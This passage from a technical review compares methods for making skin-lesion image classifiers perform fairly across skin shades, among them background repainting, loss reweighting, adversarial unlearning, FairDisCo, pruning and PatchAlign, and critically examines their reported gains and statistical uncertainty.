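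The test used 342 images that the network had not trained on, with their backgrounds replaced. Over five training runs, an ordinary network trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions lost 8.2 points of accuracy when the backgrounds changed, while CAMEO lost 2.1. The paper reports this as a nearly fourfold cut in background-driven errors. In a separate test with 150 lesions and six background shades, the share of changed diagnoses fell from 19.8% to 5.4%.

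These tests favour CAMEO, because the same software painted the test backgrounds and CAMEO's training backgrounds. The ordinary network was not trained on painted skin, so some of its errors may have come from unnatural textures or edges. The lesion outlines were also rough. Their average overlap with dermatologists' outlines was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. For about 4% of images the overlap was below 0.1, and in those the paint may have covered much of the lesion.

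The team also tested the networks on 100 real dark-skin images from the ISIC Archive, half of them melanomas. They divided these into 63 images whose features resembled the training data and 37 whose features did not. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Correct, all 100 | Correct, 63 familiar | Correct, 37 unfamiliar | AUROC, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, all training images | 82 | 54 | 28 | 0.861 |
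| Ordinary network, equal numbers | 64 | 51 | 13 | 0.796 |
| CAMEO, equal numbers | 66 | 50 | 16 | 0.676 |

CAMEO classified only two more images correctly than the network trained on the same real images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the familiar images, its AUROC was 0.12 lower. The simplest network did best by far. It was trained on all 6,998 images, without balancing the diagnoses or repainting any images.

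The paper argues that a model can't fairly be blamed for failing on images unlike its training data. But the simplest network got 28 of the 37 unfamiliar images right, so HAM10000 alone was enough to classify most of them. Balancing the diagnoses required discarding 5,450 images of other lesions, which may have removed useful variety. That loss can't be the whole explanation, because a version of CAMEO that kept all the images and repainted only melanomas scored 63%. In that version, painted skin had probably become a clue to melanoma.

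CAMEO's stability seems to come from varied backgrounds in general, whether or not they look like human skin shades. A control network trained with random backgrounds that were not based on the Fitzpatrick scale scored 81.6% on the swapped backgrounds, compared with 81.0% for CAMEO, a difference well within chance (p = 0.87). An earlier version that filled the background with a single flat colour scored only 56.4%, so some texture is probably necessary.

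The attribution maps may not be necessary either. A standard method that separates light from dark pixels matched the dermatologists' outlines better than CAMEO's maps did (0.55 against 0.43). The team expects that method to fail more often on dark skin, where lesions stand out less, but has not yet tried it with random backgrounds.

CAMEO suggests extending the method to conditions that cause redness, such as eczema and infected wounds. That would be riskier than using it for moles, because copying a red rash from light skin onto a dark background would produce the kind of unrealistic image that the paper warns generators might create.

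## Equalising accuracy by changing the training objective or the network

Researchers can keep the training images unchanged and alter the loss, the measure of error that a network learns to reduce. The new loss can give more weight to errors on some skin shades or penalise the backbone for using shade. Researchers can also change the network, for example by deleting weights that mostly help one group. Developers usually report fairer results than with ordinary training, but many of the gains are small enough to be due to chance, and some methods narrow the gap mainly by doing worse on the group that had the higher score.

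### Giving some images more weight

The usual form of reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a number that depends on its skin type and diagnosis. Du and colleagues calculated it as

Weight = number of such images expected if shade and diagnosis were unrelated / actual number

In Fitzpatrick17k, 13.5% of the images labelled with a skin type are malignant. Type VI has 635 images, so about 86 of them would be malignant if cancer were equally common at every shade. Only 61 are, so each gets a training weight of 86/61, or 1.4, while each malignant type II image gets 0.87. This weakens the association between dark skin and harmless lesions that the network could learn from the training data.

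Reweighting barely changed the accuracy gap of a ResNet-18 on Fitzpatrick17k. The difference between the skin types with the highest and lowest accuracy went from 7.5 to 7.6 points. On a DDI test set of 132 images, the network with reweighting classified four more dark-skin images correctly and four fewer of the other images.

Weights of this kind treat all type I images with the same diagnosis alike, although some type I shades are much rarer than others. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, from December 2025, instead weights each image by how rare its own shade is. The software calculates ITA for every pixel of healthy skin and compares the spread of values with the typical spread in the training set. The difference, d, is small for typical images and large for unusual ones. The software then estimates how densely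 the training images cluster around each value of d:

f(d) = 1/(n × h) × the sum over all n training images of K((d − Dᵢ)/h)

Here Dᵢ is the difference for training image i, K is a bell-shaped curve and h sets its width, so images close to d add a lot to f(d) and distant ones add little. The weight and the loss are

w(d) = 1 − (f(d) − lowest f) / (highest f − lowest f)

Loss = −log(p) × w(d)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis. If f ranges from 0.2 to 4.2, an image at 0.2 has a weight of 1, an image at 2.2 has a weight of 0.5, and an image at 4.2 has a weight of 0. Taken literally, the formula makes the network ignore the images with the most common values of d.

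The team fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained networks on HAM10000 and tried 11 ways of measuring d. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the number of training images in a range of d and the network's accuracy in that range. A correlation of zero would mean rarity no longer affects accuracy. The table shows how often each kind of reweighting brought the correlation closer to zero than ordinary training did.

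| | Weighting by category | Weighting by density |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Vision transformer | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

By this measure, category weighting came closer to zero in 18 of the 33 comparisons and density weighting in 13, with two ties, although the team concludes that density weighting did better in most cases. Density weighting looks better in the team's other comparison, of accuracy gaps between six skin types, but the test set has only 12 images of type V and four of type VI. The ordinary ResNet50 got one of those four right and the category-weighted one got three. Kalb and colleagues' check of HAM10000 suggests that such images mostly show light skin in poor light.

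Paxton and colleagues weight images by difficulty instead of rarity. They estimate the network's accuracy for each combination of diagnosis and shade, and set the weight to 1 minus that figure, so images get a weight of 0.1 where accuracy is 90% and 0.4 where it is 60%. Difficulty is arguably a better target than rarity, because classifiers often do well on rare shades. Over five training runs, the method left gaps about the same or narrowed them for three of four networks. Category weighting widened the sensitivity gap for two of the four with six shade groups.

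### Removing shade from the features

Another approach, adversarial unlearning, is meant to stop the backbone from recording skin shade. During training, a second head learns to predict skin type from the backbone's features, while the backbone learns to make that prediction fail. Developers discard the second head after training, so the finished classifier needs no shade labels.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, compared two versions. Learning Not to Learn relies mainly on gradient reversal. A gradient shows how a small change in each weight would change a loss, and training normally moves the weights against it. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the shade head's gradient before it reaches the backbone:

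Change in backbone weights = −(step size) × (diagnosis gradient − λ × shade gradient)

The backbone therefore moves towards better diagnosis and worse shade prediction, and λ sets the balance. The other version, Turning a Blind Eye (TABE), uses a confusion loss, which is lowest when the shade head gives every skin type the same probability. With N skin types and predicted probabilities p₁ to p_N,

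Confusion loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + … + log p_N)

TABE alternates between training the shade head to predict shade and training the backbone to confuse it. With two types, the backbone's confusion loss is 0.69 when the head's prediction is split evenly and 1.20 when it is split 90–10.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained networks on the type I and II growths in Fitzpatrick17k and tested them on darker skin. Unlearning skin shade using TABE with gradient reversal raised AUROC from 0.872 to 0.883 on types III and IV, and from 0.835 to 0.853 on types V and VI. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 0.037 to 0.030. But the test has only about 200 malignant and 200 benign images of types V and VI, so each AUROC for those types has a margin of error of about 0.04. Another unlearning method, Learning Not to Learn, made almost no difference. It is also unclear why unlearning should help here,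 since the part of the network that predicts shade could only learn to tell type I from type II.

They then trained on ISIC images, using ITA labels from their patch method. TABE raised AUROC on all five outside test sets, for example from 0.768 to 0.809 on Korean patients and from 0.616 to 0.707 on the clinical images of the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. These scores are not broken down by shade. The patch method often mistakes bluish or dim light for dark skin, so TABE may have taught the network to ignore lighting, which would also help it on unfamiliar images.

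### FairDisCo

Du and colleagues combined a confusion loss with a second idea in FairDisCo. Its backbone feeds three branches. One predicts the diagnosis, one predicts the skin type and supplies the confusion loss, and one applies a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images with the same diagnosis, whatever their skin type. For an image with features r, another image p of the same disease and images n of other diseases,

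Contrastive loss = −log( e^(s(r,p)/τ) / (e^(s(r,p)/τ) + the sum over all n of e^(s(r,n)/τ)) )

where s is the similarity of two sets of features and τ is a constant. With τ at 0.5, one matching image at a similarity of 0.8 and one non-matching image at 0.3 give a loss of 0.31. If training moves the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.18.

With the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, FairDisCo changed accuracy on Fitzpatrick17k very little:

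| | Average | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.1% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 86.5% | 87.8% | 89.8% | 88.3% |
| FairDisCo | 85.8% | 84.5% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 87.5% |

The gap narrowed from 7.5 to 7.2 points, and the drop on type VI amounts to one image. EOM, which compares sensitivity for each disease, rose much more, from 0.68 to 0.76, but it depends heavily on a few images. If sensitivity was lowest on the seven malignant type VI images, classifying one more of them correctly would raise EOM by 0.05 to 0.06. EOM varied even more, by 0.18, when Du and colleagues changed the weights on the two extra losses.

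On DDI, FairDisCo classified 110 of 132 images correctly, one more than the ordinary network. The extra image showed dark skin. AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.85.

FairDisCo did worse on dark skin when the training set contained only types I and II. Accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.0% on type V and from 81.4% to 77.3% on type VI, where FairDisCo classified about 26 fewer images correctly. Du and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss helps only with skin types in the training set. Without that loss, accuracy on type VI was 80.8%.

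### Can skin shade help with diagnosis?

The colour of a lesion helps identify the disease but also reveals the patient's skin shade. A backbone that discards everything related to shade may therefore lose information useful for diagnosis. *FairDITA* treats this overlap as a basic limit on methods that suppress shade. *Skin Malignancy Classification Using Patients' Skin Images and Meta-data* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2024) notes that skin cancer can look different on different skin tones.

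Features that carry no information about shade also could not support a perfect diagnosis on Fitzpatrick17k. Cancer is more common among the dataset's type II images than its type V images, so even a perfect diagnosis gives a slight clue to shade.

Du and colleagues address the objection with the contrastive loss, which rewards the backbone for keeping features that distinguish one disease from another. In their main test, even the confusion loss alone raised average accuracy from 85.1% to 85.6%, and the contrastive loss added 0.2 points. In *FairPrune*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) tried two adversarial methods on the same dataset, and average sensitivity fell from 53.8% to 51.3% with a confusion loss and to 50.7% with gradient reversal. They classified 114 conditions, whereas Du and colleagues used three broad categories, and fine distinctions between rashes may depend more on colour.

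Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating*, argue for using information about skin shade instead of removing it. Their network, FairMoE, has two versions of each convolutional layer, called experts, and a small router that chooses between them for each image. During training, an extra loss term pushes the router to send images of light and dark skin to different experts. The router's choice is partly random, so images of intermediate shade help train both experts. The router works from the image, so FairMoE needs no shade label once training ends.

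On Fitzpatrick17k, FairMoE raised the F1 score from 0.449 to 0.486 on types I to III and from 0.490 to 0.522 on types IV to VI. However, its two experts per layer nearly double the number of weights, and no ordinary network of that size was tested, so some of the gain could come from size alone.

### Pruning weights and channels

Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights to zero. Engineers normally prune the weights that matter least, to make networks smaller and faster. Wu and colleagues instead looked for weights to prune that mattered to one group and not to the other. Their ordinary VGG-11 did better on dark skin in Fitzpatrick17k, so they looked for weights that mattered a lot for dark skin and little for light skin.

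They estimated how much the loss would rise without a weight θ as ½ × h × θ², where h measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as θ changes. Calculating h separately for each group gives a score:

Score = ½ × θ² × (h for the lower-scoring group − β × h for the higher-scoring group)

The program removes the weights with the lowest scores, 5% at a time. Suppose θ is 2, β is 0.33, and h is 0.1 for light skin and 0.6 for dark skin. The score is 2 × (0.1 − 0.198), or about −0.2, so the program removes the weight early. If the two h values were swapped, the score would be 1.13 and the weight would probably stay. The formula is designed to favour removals that increase errors in the group with higher accuracy.

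Kong, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*, remove whole channels, where a channel is the map that one filter produces. For each channel in the last convolutional layer, they check whether images from the same shade group produce more similar maps than images from different groups. A channel that clearly separates the groups gets a low score. They remove the 2% of channels with the lowest scores, train the network a little more and repeat. Three rounds were enough, and removed less than 10% of the channels.

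Other teams have extended pruning. Wei and Chakraborti choose which channels to prune by several attributes at once, including sex and age. *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (2025) prunes a vision transformer without needing shade labels.

### Which group changed?

Wu, Kong and Xu, Duan and their colleagues all used Fitzpatrick17k with the same two groups, light (types I to III) and dark (types IV to VI), so the table can show how each method changed the gap. It gives sensitivity averaged over the 114 conditions, before and after each method. ME-FairPrune extends FairPrune.

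| | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion loss | 49.5% → 46.4% | 58.1% → 56.2% | 8.6 → 9.8 |
| Gradient reversal | 49.5% → 46.9% | 58.1% → 54.5% | 8.6 → 7.6 |
| FairPrune | 49.5% → 47.7% | 58.1% → 51.9% | 8.6 → 4.2 |
| ME-FairPrune | 49.5% → 53.5% | 58.1% → 52.9% | 8.6 → 0.6 |
| FairPrune with channel pruning | 49.5% → 50.4% | 58.1% → 57.6% | 8.6 → 7.2 |
| FairMoE | 46.8% → 49.7% | 51.1% → 55.4% | 4.3 → 5.7 |

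FairPrune halved the gap while lowering sensitivity by 1.8 points on light skin and 6.2 on dark skin. ME-FairPrune almost closed the gap, but more than half of the change came from lower sensitivity on dark skin. These methods treat the higher-scoring group as privileged, so on this dataset they reduce performance for patients with dark skin, the group most fairness research is meant to protect. FairMoE widened the sensitivity gap because dark skin gained more, but it was the only method in the table that improved both groups, so a hospital would have good reason to prefer it to FairPrune.

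A single score that combines accuracy and fairness can hide a loss of accuracy. Kong and colleagues use one that adds the percentage change in the F1 score to the percentage fall in a disparity. FairPrune gets a high 0.33 on one version, despite a 5% drop in the F1 score, because the average difference in specificity fell by 38%, from 0.0013 to 0.0008. Both differences are far too small to affect patients.

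Some of the changes in the table could be due to chance. The dark-skin test group has about 990 images, or roughly nine per condition, so the margin of error on each average is at least 3 points. FairPrune's loss on dark skin is larger than this margin, but the changes from channel pruning are not. Xu, Duan and colleagues later repeated channel pruning with ResNet-18 and again found a higher F1 score on light skin (0.469, up from 0.449) and no change on dark skin, which makes a small real benefit more plausible.

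Another weakness of the comparison is that Kong and colleagues' table repeats the figures Wu and colleagues published for ordinary training and FairPrune. It also lists a method called MFD with exactly the scores Wu and colleagues gave for gradient reversal, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

### PatchAlign: matching image patches to disease names

*Fair and Accurate Skin Disease Image Classification by Alignment with Clinical Labels* (Aayushman, Gaddey and colleagues, 2024) introduced PatchAlign, which keeps FairDisCo's confusion loss but replaces its contrastive loss. An ImageNet-style vision transformer divides the image into patches and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each. A language model from OpenAI turns the disease names, plus a label for healthy skin, into lists of the same kind. Training then rewards the network when patches and names match closely.

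The match uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to pair two sets:

Alignment cost = the sum over all patches i and names j of Tᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ

The value cᵢⱼ is low when patch i resembles name j, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of the match assigned to that pair. Suppose c is 0.2 between a lesion patch and "psoriasis" and 0.9 between that patch and "healthy skin", while for a clear patch the values are 0.8 and 0.1. Matching the lesion patch to "psoriasis" and the clear patch to "healthy skin" gives a total of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, while the opposite pairing gives 0.85. The full method also compares the relationships between patches with those between names. A learned mask reduces the influence of patches showing hair, rulers or background.

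Aayushman and colleagues report that PatchAlign was 88.6% accurate on Fitzpatrick17k, compared with 85.1% for FairDisCo. Over half of that difference comes from the backbone, because FairDisCo reached 87.0% with the same transformer as PatchAlign. The table compares methods using that transformer.

| | Average accuracy | Lowest skin type | Highest skin type | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.0% | 82.9% | 90.5% | 7.6 points |
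| FairDisCo | 87.0% | 83.2% | 92.6% | 9.4 points |
| PatchAlign, no healthy-skin label | 87.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% | 6.6 points |
| PatchAlign | 88.6% | 82.3% | 91.4% | 9.1 points |

The full method had the highest average accuracy, but its gap between skin types was wider than with ordinary training, and its accuracy for its worst group, type I, was slightly lower. The paper reports a PQD (lowest accuracy divided by highest) of 0.894 for the ordinary transformer, just below PatchAlign's 0.900. But all three of the ordinary transformer's fairness scores are identical to those in the next row of the table, which suggests a copying error. The PQD calculated from the ordinary transformer's accuracies is 0.916.

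Aayushman and colleagues report that on DDI, accuracy in the worst group, types III and IV, rose from 74.6% with ordinary training to 80.3% with PatchAlign, but both figures have a standard deviation of 5.7 points between runs. Their runs of FairDisCo had an average PQD of 0.78, whereas Du and colleagues had reported 0.97. With about 130 test images, a different split or training run can change the fairness score by more than the improvement reported for most methods.

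### Benchmarks that used one protocol

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ordinary training with ten other algorithms, including resampling, separate heads for each group and Learning Not to Learn. The study trained over 7,000 networks on ten medical datasets, including Fitzpatrick17k, which has skin-type labels. It chose the settings for every algorithm in the same way, whereas developers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. None of the ten was significantly fairer than ordinary training across the datasets.

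The choice among finished networks often mattered more than the algorithm. Suppose three networks have these AUROCs:

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Network B | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Network C | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If most validation images show light skin, choosing the network with the best overall performance selects A. Choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups selects C, which is worse than B for both groups, while choosing the one whose lower-scoring group does best selects B. Zong and colleagues recommend considering this last rule for diagnosis, because a network can't rank higher under it by getting worse on one group while the other stays the same. They cite earlier work showing that large image networks usually reach equal scores by lowering the better group's score, and sometimes lower both.

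The algorithms could still work in some cases despite this result, because a method that helps with only one cause of a gap would have a small average effect. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) tested this more directly by planting a known bias in medical images. Over five training runs, reweighting, unlearning and separate models for each group all reduced the resulting differences in sensitivity and false-positive rate, by varying amounts. But when the images contained no planted bias, separate models created a sensitivity gap of about 23 points. Researchers rarely know the cause of a gap in real skin images, so they can't easily tell which method suits it.

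### Fairness on new datasets

A method that equalises performance on images from its training dataset may not do so on images from another hospital. Zong and colleagues found no significant benefit on new data either, but they used chest X-rays and brain scans. *LesionTABE* (January 2026) tested this directly on skin images. The team trained networks to separate malignant from benign lesions in Fitzpatrick17k, then evaluated them on unused images from the same dataset and on PAD-UFES-20. They tried TABE, FairDisCo and a method that resamples images using a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns a compressed description of each image. Each used either an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-152 or LesionCLIP, a dermatology foundation model. The table gives EOM, averaged over five splits of the data.

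| | ResNet-152, same dataset | ResNet-152, new dataset | LesionCLIP, same dataset | LesionCLIP, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| FairDisCo | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| TABE | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| VAE | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

EOM fell by at least 0.21 in every case. With ResNet-152, FairDisCo scored highest on familiar images and lowest on new ones. The team's preferred combination, TABE with LesionCLIP, scored 0.56, which is 0.14 (a third) higher than the ordinary ResNet-152. LesionCLIP alone accounts for 0.05 of that gain and TABE for the other 0.09, which is smaller than the spread between splits (0.11).

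The new test set also contains only nine images of types V and VI, six of them malignant. Two of the nine are type VI, one malignant and one benign. If the team scored all six types separately, misclassifying either one would give that diagnosis a ratio of zero and cap EOM at 0.5. That could explain why most of the scores on new data are close to 0.5.

The team ran a similar test on eczema and psoriasis, using SCIN as the new dataset. FairDisCo with LesionCLIP had the highest PQD, 0.92, but its accuracy was lower. TABE with LesionCLIP had a balanced accuracy of 62.8% and a PQD of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-152. With accuracy this close to the 50% expected from guessing, a high PQD may partly reflect a network that has learned little.

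In *MIFR* (August 2026), Njih, Fodjo and colleagues compared FairDisCo and PatchAlign with a new method, also called MIFR. MIFR uses FairDisCo's losses plus a term that favours similar features for clinical and dermoscopic images of the same lesion. The researchers trained ImageNet-pretrained transformers to recognise melanoma, moles and basal cell carcinoma in two datasets, and used PAD-UFES-20 to test them on new data.

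| | Accuracy, familiar data | Gap, familiar data | Accuracy, new data | Gap, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1% | 6.9 points | 75.3% | 20.7 points |
| FairDisCo | 93.8% | 7.7 points | 78.4% | 14.8 points |
| PatchAlign | 93.8% | 9.9 points | 75.0% | 7.6 points |
| MIFR | 93.3% | 5.4 points | 85.1% | 14.1 points |

All three methods had a smaller gap than ordinary training on the new images, which is more encouraging than the ResNet-152 results. The results were less favourable on PQD, which Njih and colleagues define using accuracy within each diagnosis. On the new images, MIFR's PQD fell from 0.87 to 0.54 and FairDisCo's was 0.56, both below the 0.61 for ordinary training. Njih and colleagues attribute MIFR's fall to the mix of diseases, since basal cell carcinoma makes up 74% of the new images and was much less common in training. All of these scores are uncertain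 because PAD-UFES-20 has few images of dark skin.

Results on familiar images were also a poor predictor of results on new ones. PatchAlign had the widest accuracy gap of the four on familiar data but the narrowest on PAD-UFES-20.
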